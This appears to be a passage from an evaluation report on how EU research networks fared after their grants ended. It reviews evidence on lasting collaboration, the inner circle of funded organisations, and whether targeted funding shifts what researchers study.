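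Institutes could sign a letter of intent without paying anything, and some left when the EU money ended. Some of these later returned, and five institutes from outside the old network had joined by the end of the transitional year. IMISCOE's *Member Institutes* now lists 75. This growth is better evidence that members value the network than growth under EU funding would be, because each institute has to pay the fee from its own budget.

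ALTER-Net kept going with support from its members and the Norwegian government. Its final report, *A Long-Term Biodiversity, Ecosystem and Awareness Research Network* (Parr, Sier and colleagues, 2009), records that 22 of the 24 partners signed an agreement to continue, all except a forest research centre at the University of Göttingen and a science centre in Bristol. The partners agreed to contribute to a new secretariat at the Norwegian Institute for Nature Research (NINA), and the Norwegian government paid for part of it. Looking back after twenty years, NINA wrote that funding from the Research Council of Norway had enabled the network to continue.

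Norway was willing to pay more than its share of the secretariat's costs, perhaps because a Norwegian institute would run the network. IGB's *Alternet* now describes the network as an independent non-profit organisation.

Two assessments during the grant found that the network's partners were still far from full integration. Scientists often wanted short joint projects that would produce results quickly, while its managers wanted partnership agreements, common data systems and a shared research agenda. Parr and colleagues called this tension the hardest part of building the network.

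### Merging into something larger

EuroMarine united the research communities of three FP6 networks: EUR-OCEANS, Marine Genomics Europe and MarBEF. At least two of them had already set up their own follow-up bodies. From 2011 to 2013, an FP7 project planned the merger, and the project's *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS says that members' fees would pay for the core activities. According to EuroMarine's *Organisation and governance*, 66 organisations signed the founding agreement in June 2014. IRD, a French research institute, managed the budget until EuroMarine's own association took over in 2019.

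The merger has lasted, but it has not grown as IMISCOE has. By 2019, EuroMarine had 59 members, 51 of which had votes and contributed to the budget. It needed a second round of EU money before its members took over the costs, so both repeated grants and fees kept it going.

The Commission's 2010 offer of help to earlier networks had much the same purpose as the EuroMarine planning project. CORDIS lists the topic on "durable integration" under FP7's programme for food, agriculture, fisheries and biotechnology, so the offer did not cover all 167 networks. A network in computing or the social sciences would have had to seek help elsewhere.

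Marine Genomics Europe's second descendant is the European Marine Biological Resource Centre, a set of research facilities that scientists from many institutions can use. EMBRC-ERIC's *The Statutes of the European Marine Biological Resource Centre* trace the idea to the FP6 network. Similarly, ALTER-Net helped create LTER-Europe, which links sites where ecologists take measurements over many years. Parr and colleagues expected the ALTER-Net partnership to last a few years and LTER-Europe to last decades.

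A list of surviving networks would miss this kind of success. Because users need a database or field station to stay open, a government may support it long after losing interest in the network that proposed it. But the longer the successor exists, the harder it is to say how much of it results from the original grant. Ecologists had field sites before ALTER-Net, and some might have linked them without the network.

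### How much joint research survived?

The surviving networks still run events and training. Alternet holds a conference every two years. At the time of NINA's account, it was preparing its seventeenth summer school, and more than 500 young researchers had taken part. IMISCOE has research groups, publications, training and awards as well as events. All of these activities bring researchers into contact, but a good summer school can also affect what they study. Students at ALTER-Net's early schools reported changing their doctoral research to include what they had learned.

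The networks' own funds for joint work are small. Alternet Europe (2025) advertised €10,000 for successful proposals in its second call for collaborative projects. That would pay for about five weeks of a full-time researcher's time at the early-2000s cost of about €100,000 a year, and less at today's salaries. EuroMarine offers members grants for fellowships and for workshops on emerging research topics. Its members can also help decide how the network spends its small budget, but they don't make joint decisions about their own laboratories.

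Larger joint projects need money from elsewhere. NINA cites several EU-funded projects as proof that Alternet's partners work together, and IMISCOE's members had won outside funding for joint proposals before their grant ended. The networks may well have made these projects easier to start, but neither NINA nor IMISCOE compared network members with similar institutes outside the networks.

### A network that ended

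Of these cases, ReSIST is the closest in subject to AI safety research. It brought together specialists in dependability, security and human factors to keep large computer systems working despite faults, users' mistakes and attacks. Its 39-month grant began in January 2006. The University of Southampton's *ReSIST* lists the project as ended, and no successor organisation is apparent. ReSIST's *Resilient Computing Curriculum* (2009) remains as a plan for teaching the subject, and the partners also built a prototype knowledge base.

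Two differences may help explain why ReSIST ended and IMISCOE did not. ReSIST had a shorter grant, so its members had less time to arrange other funding, and its field already had plenty of meetings. The ReSIST home page lists eight conferences held between May and December 2008, several of them in long-established series that did not depend on the network. Researchers who could meet at these had less reason to pay for another organisation. The end of ReSIST therefore doesn't show that its members stopped collaborating.

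A network's survival may also depend on the type of members it has. IMISCOE's members included institutes devoted to migration research, whose directors sat on its board and could commit their budgets. Many of ALTER-Net's partners were national environmental institutes with a similar interest in the network's subject. HiPEAC is largely a community of individuals, who would find it harder to replace an EU grant with their own money. But this pattern is based on very few cases and was noticed only after the outcomes were known.

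The four survivors descend from six of the 167 FP6 networks, since EuroMarine had three predecessors. The survival rate is therefore at least 3.6 per cent, and could be higher because other networks may have survived under new names. The features that the survivors share explain little without the same information about the networks that ended. If 90 per cent of all the networks had run a summer school or a conference, four networks picked at random would all have had one about 66 per cent of the time, even if such events did not help networks survive. The same problem applies to membership fees, because nobody has counted the networks that tried to charge them and failed. An evaluator could settle much of this by tracing all 167 networks, recording which had planned for fees, found a host for their secretariat or won another grant before the EU money ended, and checking which were still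 active ten years later.

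## Do funded partners keep working together after the money ends?

A network's survival is a poor indicator of whether its members still work together. Studies of grants in New Zealand, France and Poland found that funded partners collaborated more than similar partners who did not get grants. The gain was moderate, and in France much of it seems to have replaced work with outsiders. There is less evidence that such gains last. The French data stop at about the time the grants ended, and in EU networks collaboration fell once the funding stopped.

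### Fewer partnerships, but more productive ones

Defazio, Lockett and Wright (2009), in *Funding incentives, collaborative dynamics and scientific productivity*, followed 294 researchers in 39 EU-funded networks over 15 years. Researchers could get the funding only by collaborating, so some presumably took on partners they would not otherwise have chosen. After the funding ended, there were fewer collaborations within the networks, but they raised researchers' output, which they had not done during the grant.

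If output per partnership rises after a grant ends, the reason could be that weak partnerships end and good ones continue. Suppose a researcher has ten partners during a grant. Four of the partnerships each produce one paper a year, and the other six produce nothing. If those six end when the money stops, output per partnership rises from 0.4 papers a year to 1, although none of the partnerships has improved.

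The same pattern would appear if partners learned to work together better over time. Partners from different laboratories need time to understand each other's methods, as the members of Cascade found. If all ten partnerships started at 0.4 papers a year and the four that survived improved to 1, the averages would be the same as in the sorting example. Publication delays may also contribute.

Defazio and colleagues concluded that partnerships formed to win funding may promote effective collaboration in the longer run, which is closer to the learning explanation. An analyst could test this by checking whether the surviving partnerships were already the most productive ones during the grant. If so, the grant mainly served as a trial period, and a funder might do better to pay for many short trials. If they instead improved with time, keeping fewer partners together for longer would make more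 sense.

The study's main weakness is that all 294 researchers belonged to funded networks. It compares different periods of their careers and has no comparison group of researchers whose networks the EU turned down. Some of the decline would probably have happened anyway, because many collaborations are temporary. Davies and colleagues compared pairs of New Zealand researchers with themselves over time and found that a pair was about 33 percentage points less likely to publish together in a given year if it had done so in the previous ten years. Their method may exaggerate the drop, but the result suggests that collaborations tend to run for a while and then stop. A decline after the grant can also leave a lasting gain, if collaboration stays above its original level.

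### Applying together and winning together

The New Zealand data are a good test of whether applying together is enough to start lasting collaborations, because they cover both successful and unsuccessful applications to the Marsden Fund. If it were enough, a funding competition would be a cheap way to integrate a field, even though most applicants lose.

About 43 per cent of the pairs who applied together between 2000 and 2018 also published together in that period. Of the pairs who did both, 46 per cent applied first, 41 per cent published first, and the rest did both in the same year. Davies and colleagues did not count papers from before 2000, so some of the pairs counted as applying first may have published together earlier.

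In the main estimate, pairs that had applied together in the previous ten years were 13.8 percentage points more likely to publish together in a given year. This is a large difference, since the pairs behind the estimate published together in about 27 per cent of the years observed. Winning the grant added another 1.5 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Taking part in the competition therefore seems to matter, whether or not the pair wins.

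But these figures include papers published as little as one year after the application. A Marsden grant typically lasts up to three years and could hardly have produced any papers by then. When the gap between application and publication is three or four years, the pattern reverses and only winning the grant matters.

Researchers probably apply together when they already have a promising idea or a project under way, and soon publish the results whether or not they get the grant. If writing the proposal had created a working relationship, its effect should have lasted longer than two years. If so, the application is a sign that a collaboration is going well, and the grant helps it continue. The first-round proposal was only a one-page summary, which might be too little to have much effect, but even the pairs who went on to write a full proposal were no more likely to publish together later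 unless they won. Preparing an EU network took far more work and many more meetings than a Marsden application, so it could have had more effect.

The size of the effect of winning is uncertain. The central estimate is that winning raises a pair's odds of publishing together by 89 per cent after four years. For a pair with a 25 per cent chance of publishing together in a given year, that would raise the chance to about 39 per cent. Each researcher belongs to many pairs, so the observations are not independent. Davies and colleagues recalculated the margin of error to allow for this, and with the wider margin the new chance could be anywhere from 26 to 53 per cent.

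Selection is less of a problem than it might seem. *The effect of public funding on research output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) found no systematic evidence that the Marsden panels could tell which second-round proposals would do best. If the panels could not predict success, the winners were probably not much more likely than the unsuccessful applicants to publish together anyway. However, the two studies are not independent, because they share two authors. Davies and colleagues disclose that one of the two works for the organisation that administers the fund.

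The estimates of the effect of winning also leave out about 25,000 of the 46,000 pairs, because the method relies on changes within a pair and these pairs never published together between 2010 and 2018. The results therefore show how much a grant changed the odds of collaboration for pairs who published together at least once in those years, but not what proportion of all funded pairs kept working together.

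With the four-year gap, the model compares the years that fall four to thirteen years after a pair won a grant with the pair's other years. Most of these grants would have ended by then, so the result is evidence that collaboration continued after the money ended. But some of the papers would still have reported the funded work. An eight-year gap would exclude most of those papers but leave only two years of publication data, instead of six.

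### French clusters

The French government's LabEx programme (*Laboratoires d'Excellence*) comes closer to a large research network. It funded clusters of research units that planned to work on a common theme. The average cluster had 15 units and about 275 researchers, many of whom may have taken little part. The French research agency funded 171 of the 436 proposals it received in 2010 and 2011, with an average of €8.8 million each over eight years. That is about €73,000 a year per unit, compared with the Marimon panel's estimate of €45,000 a year per partner in an FP6 network.

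Carayol, Henry and Lanoë (2022), in *Stimulating Collaborations*, obtained the reviewers' grades for nearly all the proposals. They focused on those with middling grades, which had a 20 to 80 per cent chance of success. They argued that the final choice among these was close to random, because it depended on things like spreading the clusters across the country. They also excluded researchers who were in more than one proposal. This left about 7,000 researchers in 79 clusters, some funded and some not.

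Researchers in the funded clusters had an average of 0.22 more co-authors a year from within their own cluster than those in the rejected ones, an increase of 16 per cent, with a margin of error from about 4 to 28 per cent. If the estimate holds for every member of an average cluster, about 30 more pairs publish together each year, on top of about 190. The effect grew steadily and reached about 30 per cent by the end of the data. The number of first-time co-authors within the cluster rose by 19 per cent, so some of the ties were new.

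Total collaboration changed much less. The researchers published 0.15 more papers a year with colleagues from their cluster, but 0.10 fewer without them. About two-thirds of the additional papers therefore seem to have replaced other papers, although the estimated decline is only borderline statistically significant. Davies and colleagues had raised the same possibility for New Zealand but did not test it.

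Who the outside co-authors were matters a great deal to a funder that wants to integrate a field. The cluster may have brought its own field together with little downside if they worked in unrelated areas, but if they were in other groups working on the same problems, the programme may have strengthened one part of the field while loosening its ties to the rest.

The policy had no clear effect on output. The best estimate is a gain of about 4 per cent in publications, weighted by how often papers in the same journal are cited, but this could easily be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper, *Stimulating Peer Effects?* (Carayol, Henry and Lanoe, 2020), reported a modest positive effect on productivity, so this result is sensitive to how the analysis is done. The finding on collaboration has held up better. The version Carayol and colleagues published in the *Review of Economics and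 Statistics* in 2025 again reports an increase of up to 30 per cent.

Collaborations changed most for researchers whose work the original proposal had not cited. Their ties with the cited researchers increased by 33 per cent, and they published 22 per cent more papers with keywords from the cluster's theme. The increase in papers is small in absolute terms, at one additional paper per researcher every twelve years. It might also reflect a change of vocabulary more than a change of subject, since one matching keyword was enough for a paper to count.

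The government had not made collaboration within the clusters an explicit goal, so researchers were probably not publishing together just to satisfy the funder. But many clusters held internal calls for projects that required at least two of their founding laboratories to take part. In a small survey of leading members of ten funded clusters, respondents also mentioned joint seminars, shared facilities and joint supervision of doctoral students. These activities probably differ in how long their effects last. A project created for an internal call may end when the call does, while two professors who have supervised a student together can easily keep working together.

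The data can't show which of these happened, because they cover publications only up to 2019 and the eight-year grants began in 2011 and 2012. The 30 per cent increase is therefore a result from the last years of funding, not a measure of durable integration. Another weakness is that researchers in the rejected clusters started with slightly more internal co-authors than those in the funded ones. This would matter if the two groups had already been converging, but Carayol and colleagues found no sign of that in the years before the grants.

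### Polish consortia

To get a grant from Poland's In-Tech programme, consortia of companies and research organisations needed an application score above a set threshold. *Can Grants to Consortia Spur Innovation and Science-Industry Collaboration?* (Bruhn and McKenzie, 2019) compares consortia just above the threshold with those just below it, using a 2016 survey of 400 applicants to the 2012 and 2013 calls.

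McKenzie summarised the results in the World Bank's *Can government subsidies spur science-industry collaboration and innovation?* About 85 per cent of the consortia had collaborated before they applied, but the grant still raised the chance of a new collaboration among the members by 14 to 18 percentage points. It also raised the share of projects completed from about 20 per cent to nearly 80 per cent. This is strong evidence that the grants led to work that would not otherwise have happened, because most projects that narrowly missed funding did not go ahead in full.

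The effects were mostly limited to the funded project. Winning a grant raised the chance of applying for a patent related to the project from about 15 to 60 per cent, and made partners more likely to publish a paper about it. It had no significant effect on patents or papers from other projects. If the grant had taught the partners to work together more generally, we might expect some effect on their other work, though three or four years may have been too short for one to appear.

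The survey relied on applicants' own reports, and winners have a reason to describe the results favourably. It is also unclear how many of the new collaborations could continue without a subsidy. Some may have been extensions of the funded project, although applicants probably did not count the project itself, because the 14 to 18 point increase is much smaller than the increase in completed projects.

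### When the funding never really stops

A partnership can last for decades because it keeps winning grants. *Understanding the Long Term Impact of the Framework Programme* (Arnold, Mahieu and colleagues, 2011) found that this was common in EU research. The study, done for the European Commission, drew on past evaluations, publication records, interviews and six case studies. A core of major organisations took part in one framework programme after another, while many others, particularly small companies, took part only once or twice. Networks changed slowly, as existing members tried out new partners and gradually admitted them.

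This stability could mean that the programmes had created durable ties, or that the same organisations kept working together because the EU kept paying them to. Arnold and colleagues could not tell which, because nobody had examined whether the core organisations played the same role in collaborations without EU money. They also lacked a good comparison group, since so many of Europe's leading research organisations took part. They said there was no systematic evidence on how individual networks developed, and that their own interpretation was based essentially on anecdote.

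Their case studies suggest that timing may matter. In quantum computing, EU funding arrived when the field was just emerging and helped researchers to organise and agree on an agenda. In brain research, where a strong field already existed, the funding was less decisive. But the EU continued to fund both fields, and Arnold and colleagues argued that its influence depended on having money to offer, so they did not think it could simply become an adviser.

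*Assessing the impacts of convening experts* (2024) covers an even longer period of support: four decades of a programme on gravity and the extreme universe run by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. CIFAR paid for meetings and provided some seed funding, while national agencies paid for most of the research. The study concludes that long-term funding for meetings produces stronger collaboration networks, even without large team grants. But CIFAR chose leading researchers, who would probably have built strong networks anyway, so the result is less encouraging for funders with small budgets than it appears. Because the support continued, the study also provides little evidence about what happens after funding ends.

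### How large an effect, and for how long?

| Study | Compared with | Time observed | Collaboration between partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defazio and colleagues | The same researchers in other periods | Before, during and after funding | Fell after funding |
| Davies and colleagues | Other applicants, and the same pairs in other years | 4 to 13 years after a winning application | Odds of a joint paper up 89% |
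| Carayol and colleagues | Rejected clusters with similar grades | Up to about the end of the grant | Up 16% on average, 30% in the last years |
| Bruhn and McKenzie | Consortia just below the threshold | 3 to 4 years after the call | New collaboration 14 to 18 points more likely |

The New Zealand effect looks much larger than the French one, but the two programmes funded very different groups. A Marsden team had at most eight members, all signed up to the same project. A French cluster had hundreds, and Carayol and colleagues counted everyone in the partner units. Arnold and colleagues also cite weak evidence that, in the framework programmes, teams of up to five partners published jointly at a higher rate than larger teams, and that their rate rose more over time.

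The French result is therefore the better guide for a large consortium. It suggests that a well-funded cluster can raise collaboration among its members by between 15 and 30 per cent by the later years of a long grant. An international network might achieve less, because the French clusters mostly connected people who already worked near each other. Researchers' total collaboration would also rise by less if they wrote fewer papers with outsiders.

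The New Zealand study gives good reason to think that some of the effect on collaboration outlasts a three-year grant, at least in small teams, but it does not show how quickly the effect fades. The EU study suggests that large networks lose part of what they gain, but does not show how much. Together, the studies support an effect that lasts through the grant and for the few years in which papers from it are still appearing. They provide little evidence that a large network still changes who works with whom ten years later.

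Collaborations between researchers from different fields may be especially hard to maintain. *Team careers in science* (2024), a study of persistent research teams, found that teams with more diverse knowledge took longer to form and broke up sooner. This may be partly because interdisciplinary research has had less success in winning grants. Whatever the reason, the collaborations that would do most to integrate a fragmented field probably don't last as long as those between similar researchers, and an average across all pairs would hide the difference.

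The French programme offers the best chance of a firmer answer. Carayol and colleagues have already matched funded clusters with similar rejected ones, so they could extend the comparison to papers published after the grants ended. They could see whether the 30 per cent increase lasted and whether the researchers went back to their outside co-authors.

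## Does network funding connect new partners or strengthen an established core?

A grant that raises collaboration among its partners does less to integrate a field if those partners were already the field's best-connected groups. Some see the EU's framework programmes as funding an inner circle of organisations that know each other from earlier projects, while others see them as bringing in outsiders, who gain the most. There is good evidence for both views because they concern different things. Many of the same universities and research institutes have held central positions in successive programmes, but joint projects seem to raise joint publication most, in percentage terms, between places that had published little or nothing together.

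### The inner circle

Breschi and Cusmano (2004), in *Unveiling the Texture of a European Research Area*, mapped the network of organisations that had shared projects under the framework programmes. They found that it had a large "oligarchic core", which had become more central and better connected from one programme to the next. In a network with a core and a periphery, the few well-connected members of the core have ties to each other, and everyone else has ties mainly to them. They argued that the EU's newer initiatives to link leading research centres would build on the existing network, so it mattered how that network had formed.

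*The structure of R&D collaboration networks in the European Framework Programmes* (Roediger-Schluga and Barber, 2006) also found a stable core, mainly of universities and research institutes, across the first five programmes, which ran from 1984 to 2002. About a third of the organisations in each earlier programme also took part in the fifth.

Yet more than two-thirds of the participants in FP5 were new. Most of the newcomers were firms, which took part in an average of 1.9 projects, compared with 4.6 for universities. A programme can therefore have many newcomers and still a stable core. Suppose that 30 established organisations take part in ten projects each and 70 newcomers take part in one each. The newcomers make up 70 per cent of participants but fill only 70 of the 370 places, or 19 per cent.

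Roediger-Schluga and Barber found that large projects had included few of the pivotal organisations, so making projects bigger may not connect outsiders to the core. They ranked projects by centrality, meaning how closely shared members connected them to other projects, and found that its correlation with size was only 0.3 to 0.4. FP5's "thematic networks" had about 17 partners on average, twice as many as its ordinary research projects, but were much less common among the most central projects than among the largest.

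This result is more convincing because the method favoured large projects. It counted every pair of partners as connected, although many partners in a large project may never work together. Roediger-Schluga and Barber concluded that creating larger projects might not be the best way to connect European research, and that projects needed to include pivotal organisations. They also credited large projects with reaching many peripheral organisations. But a newcomer to a thirty-partner project with no well-connected members gains up to 29 contacts and little access to anyone else.

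*ERAnets* (Wagner, Cave and colleagues, 2005) examined the first two rounds of FP6 information technology grants, including 42 Networks of Excellence. Academic institutions held the central positions in these networks. Small and medium-sized firms made up 11 per cent of the organisations, compared with 24 per cent in the Integrated Projects. Across FP6, smaller firms tended to be at the edges and to join through larger organisations, which acted as gatekeepers.

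Wagner and colleagues found that FP6 networks were more likely than research networks outside the framework programmes to include small firms and organisations from new member states, and to bring universities and companies together. The programmes may therefore have been more open than the alternatives, even if they had an inner circle.

A core can also be useful. Breschi, Cassi and colleagues (2009) found that highly connected organisations in the same part of FP6 helped spread knowledge. They recommended developing more of these hubs while drawing in more small firms.

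### Which pairs gain the most?

A map of funded projects can't show whether the funding changed how people collaborate, because the grants create the ties it shows. *Acquisition of European research funds and its effect on international scientific collaboration*, by Hoekman, Scherngell and colleagues, therefore compares joint projects with joint papers. It divides 25 European countries into 254 regions and counts the articles that each pair of regions in different countries published together from 2000 to 2007. It then matches these counts with FP5 and FP6 projects in environmental research, life sciences and information technology.

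Paris and London share many projects and many papers, but this may only be because both are large. To allow for size, Hoekman and colleagues used a gravity model, which takes its name from Newton's law. In its simplest form, it predicts the joint papers of regions A and B as follows:

expected joint papers = k × (papers of A)ᵃ × (papers of B)ᵇ / (distance)ᶜ

The analyst estimates k and the exponents from the data, then adds other factors, such as a shared language or joint projects. A factor matters if pairs that have it publish more together than their size and distance predict. In one version of the model, doubling the distance between two regions reduced their joint papers by 14 to 21 per cent, depending on the research area. A language difference reduced them by 35 to 39 per cent.

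Hoekman and colleagues first used a similar model to predict which regions would share projects in FP6. Past shared projects were a much better predictor than past joint papers. Pairs of regions that had shared 10 per cent more projects in the same research area under FP5 shared 0.4 to 1.1 per cent more in FP6. Having 10 per cent more joint papers made a difference of 0.1 per cent at most, too small to distinguish from zero. Shared FP5 projects in other areas made no clear difference either, so general skill at winning EU grants probably doesn't explain the result. Any inner circle seems to consist more of past project partners than of past co-authors.

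From this, Hoekman and colleagues concluded that regions that often published together did not get a disproportionate share of the funding. But their model takes each region's total number of FP6 projects as given and tests only whether close collaborators shared more projects than those totals would predict. If Paris had twenty times as many projects as a poorer region, the model would not count this as favouring Paris. The conclusion is therefore compatible with an oligarchic core.

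They then estimated how joint projects affected joint papers from 2003 to 2007. In almost half of the observations, the pair had published nothing together in the previous three years. Among these, sharing one project instead of none was associated with 21 to 27 per cent more joint papers.

To see whether closer pairs gained less, they added an interaction term, which lets the effect of joint projects vary with the number of earlier joint papers. It was negative in all three areas, at −0.074, −0.066 and −0.069, so the percentage gain shrinks as earlier papers increase. In information technology, the exponent that governs the effect is:

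e = 0.281 − 0.069 × [ln(1 + earlier joint papers) − 1.12]

Here 1.12 is the average value of the logarithm. Assuming that Hoekman and colleagues added one to each count before taking logarithms, so that they could include pairs with a count of zero, going from no joint projects to one multiplies the expected number of joint papers by 2ᵉ.

| Joint papers in the previous three years | e | Gain from one joint project |
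|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 14% |
| 50 | 0.09 | 6% |
| 200 | −0.01 | About zero |

Hoekman and colleagues suggested that regions with strong ties had other sources of money, which the EU grants partly replaced. The French clusters provide some support for this, because much of their extra joint work seems to have replaced other papers.

A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that the same absolute gain is a larger percentage of a smaller total. Suppose every joint project produced one extra joint paper a year, wherever the partners were. That would be a gain of 30 per cent for two regions that had published 10 papers together in three years, 6 per cent for a pair with 50, and 1.5 per cent for a pair with 200. The interaction term would be negative even though every project had added the same number of papers. But this can't explain the whole pattern, because when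 Hoekman and colleagues analysed the best-connected pairs separately, joint projects had no detectable effect, or sometimes a negative one.

Regional data are also an imperfect guide to what happens among individual researchers. A project might transform the work of a dozen people in Paris and London without visibly changing the thousands of papers the two cities produce. Two scientists may also be old friends even if their regions have no joint publications. The French study followed individuals, and it also found the largest gains among those the proposals had not cited.

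The follow-up was also short. The main estimates count projects from the previous three years, and an additional test counts those from the previous five. According to Roediger-Schluga and Barber, EU research projects lasted nearly three years on average, so many of the papers probably reported the funded work. Hoekman and colleagues also had no rejected applicants for comparison. They argued that selection was not a serious problem because earlier joint papers barely predicted joint funding. But, as in New Zealand, partners may have applied together because they already had work under way.

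### What happened to countries that joined later?

Five years is too short to see whether outsiders eventually join the core. In *Collaboration, Integration, and Thematic Exploration in European Framework Programmes*, Orsanigo, Louf and colleagues (2026) followed 32 countries through all nine programmes from 1984 to the end of 2025. In their network, two countries have a tie if organisations from both take part in the same project, and the tie is stronger the more projects they share. The network grew from 17 countries in FP1 to all 32 in FP4.

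Orsanigo and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini index of projects per head of population, which is zero if every country has the same number per head and approaches one if a single country has them all. Inequality peaked in FP3 and FP4, when most of the new countries joined, and the index later settled between 0.30 and 0.35. When they followed a fixed group of countries over time, they found that inequality within it fell markedly after its newest members joined, although it has risen slightly in recent programmes.

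They also measured how efficiently information could flow through the network. Efficiency fell when new countries entered, but each group of countries became better connected in later programmes. This is evidence that newcomers can move in from the periphery, but doing so took several programmes, far longer than a typical Network of Excellence grant lasted.

The country averages can hide concentration within countries, because a country can become well connected through one or two institutes in its capital. Orsanigo and colleagues found a Gini index of 0.70 for the number of projects per region in Horizon 2020 (2014 to 2020). This figure doesn't adjust for population, so it isn't directly comparable with the one for countries. Part of the concentration also arises because national research institutes have their headquarters in regions such as Île-de-France.

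The greater weakness is that the network includes only funded projects, so it has no data on collaboration outside the grants. The EU normally requires partners from more than one country, so more projects and larger consortia will connect countries more closely whether or not their researchers want to work together.

Hladchenko (2026), in *Evolving scientific collaboration among EU member states, candidate countries and global partners*, measured how often countries published articles together from 2000 to 2024, relative to what their overall output would predict. A value of 1 means as often as predicted. For the 13 countries that joined the EU in 2004 or later, the estimated value rose from 0.39 to 0.74 for collaboration with 14 older members and from 0.78 to 2.91 for collaboration among themselves.

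On this measure, the newer members have become better connected to the older ones and much better connected to each other. The measure is not symmetrical, however, and the older members' figure for collaboration with the newer ones reached 1.15. Hladchenko also counted each paper in full for every country involved, so papers with authors from many countries carry a lot of weight.

Collaboration among the newer members peaked around 2012 and 2018, near the ends of FP7 and Horizon 2020. Hladchenko took this as a sign that the EU's funding cycles drive collaboration. If so, some of the gain depends on continued grants. But collaboration with the United States, which is not formally associated with the programmes, peaked at similar times, so something else may have contributed.

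### Repeated partnerships in food research

Kronegger and colleagues studied 1,530 institutions that took part in 226 FP7 projects on food, agriculture, fisheries and biotechnology from 2008 to 2014. Of these institutions, 1,048, including 86 per cent of the firms, took part in only one project, so they had no opportunity to work with the same partner on a second.

Kronegger and colleagues analysed the remaining 482 institutions with a block model, which sorts members of a network into groups with similar patterns of ties and shows how strongly each group connects to the others. They counted a tie as lasting if two institutions shared at least two projects. About 28 per cent of the ties among the 482 did.

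A Dutch agricultural research foundation, with 94 projects, and France's national institute for agricultural research, with 83, formed a group of their own. The next most active institution had 34 projects. More than 70 per cent of the pair's ties to the 241 institutions in the four next most connected groups were lasting. Five other research organisations formed a second bridging group, and the network fragmented when Kronegger and colleagues removed all seven institutions in the two groups.

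The high rate of repetition may reflect how many projects the two institutions won more than a preference for familiar partners. Kronegger and colleagues suggested that trust plays a large part in how coordinators choose partners, but an institution with 94 of the 226 projects will meet the same partners again by chance. If projects drew their members at random, a partner that took part in five would have a 69 per cent chance of sharing at least two with that institution.

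The block model also identified a group of 42 institutions that had lasting ties to each other and to the seven hubs but almost no ties to anyone else, possibly because a large consortium won a second project with much the same membership. Nearly a quarter of the 42 were from newer member states, the highest share of any group. Since institutions can keep the same partners without becoming part of the wider network, a funder should not treat repeated collaboration as proof that a field is integrating.

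### When does each view hold?

Established organisations do hold the central positions, as the inner-circle view claims, especially where entry costs are high. CORDIS's summary of CAIRN, a study of the networks formed under the first six programmes, reports high entry costs for newcomers. In aerospace, industry dominated and the group of leading universities and research institutes changed little. Energy and environmental research integrated new organisations better, perhaps because more of its results were public goods, which companies had less reason to guard.

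The evidence that funding connects outsiders is stronger when the question is what an additional project changes. Two groups with no joint papers have more room to start collaborating, and may have no other source of money for it. But this evidence comes from outsiders who had already joined a project. It doesn't show that the programmes were good at finding outsiders, or that the new ties lasted.

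A consortium can include outsiders and strengthen its core if each newcomer works mainly with the coordinator. The newcomers then depend on a few brokers, as most food research institutions did. They are more likely to become part of the field if they join further projects, work with each other and eventually lead their own. In food research, institutions from newer member states made up 14 per cent of the total but only 6 per cent of those that coordinated a project.

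## Does network funding change what researchers study?

A grant can change whom researchers work with without changing their topics or methods. A study of American biomedical scientists suggests that getting established researchers to change direction even slightly costs far more than the EU's networks paid their partners. Funders may have more influence by drawing new people into a subject or keeping people who would otherwise leave. None of the studies separates the effect of funding a consortium from the effect of funding in general.

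### Four routes to a new direction

A funder can shift a field's direction by moving existing researchers onto a different topic or by drawing in new ones, such as students and people from neighbouring fields. It can also sustain work that would otherwise have stopped. Researchers may instead relabel their existing work, describing it in the funder's terms without changing it.

These routes are easy to confuse if we only count the researchers working on a topic. Imagine a field of 100 researchers, 10 of whom work on a topic that a funder wants to promote. Five years later, 30 people list the topic in their proposals. Twenty researchers may have switched to it, twenty newcomers may have arrived, or twenty people may have changed only their proposals. If the count instead stays at 10, the funding may have had no effect, or it may have kept researchers from abandoning the topic.

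### The price of a small move

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's dominant funder of biomedical research, runs open competitions in which scientists propose their own topics. It also issues targeted calls, which reserve money for topics the NIH chooses. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) used these calls to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to switch topics.

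About 140,000 scientists could have responded to the calls, which gave Myers over 20 million pairs of a scientist and a call. The chance that a given scientist applied to a given call was about 5 in 10,000. For each pair, Myers measured how similar the call was to the scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm developed to find related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. It scores documents a and b by adding up the topics they share:

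similarity(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b), where w(j, x) = λ(j, x) × √(1/fⱼ)

Here fⱼ is the frequency of topic j across all documents, and λ is larger if the topic occurs more often in document x. Rare topics count for more, so other things being equal, a shared topic found in one document in 10,000 adds 100 times as much to the score as one found in one in 100.

Myers then estimated how a scientist's chance of applying depended on similarity, the money on offer and the expected number of rivals. Rivals matter because more money attracts more of them. To estimate their number, Myers predicted every scientist's chance of applying and summed the predictions for each call. Accounting for rivals nearly doubled the estimated effect of money.

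Even so, money had much less influence than a project's similarity to a scientist's past work. Scientists needed about four times as much expected funding to accept a project that was one standard deviation less similar. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract is reproduced in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra funding needed at $1 million a year. Together, the two figures imply a starting level of about $330,000 a year, not far from the NIH's average first-year award of about $400,000.

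A standard deviation is a short distance on this scale. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be one standard deviation closer to that work than the average next project. A vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, also in rhesus monkeys, would be an average distance away, and a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses would be one standard deviation further than average. Myers estimates that this scientist would want four times the expected funding to choose the immunodeficiency vaccine over the dengue vaccine.

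Targeted calls attract mainly people who already work on something close. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1 per cent for similarity to the call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. The NIH also paid far less than it would take to get researchers to change direction. Myers found that its targeted awards were only about 9 per cent larger in their first year than open awards in the same area and year.

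The estimate may be too high for some purposes. NIH staff said they used targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, and scientists may have avoided those topics for good reasons. Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, say it is often hard to tell whether a neglected area lacks money or scientific opportunities. If it lacks opportunities, part of the price compensates scientists for taking on a poor topic, rather than for the topic's distance from their previous work. Biomedical laboratories also often need pieces of equipment that cost over $100,000 each, so a theorist might switch topics for less money.

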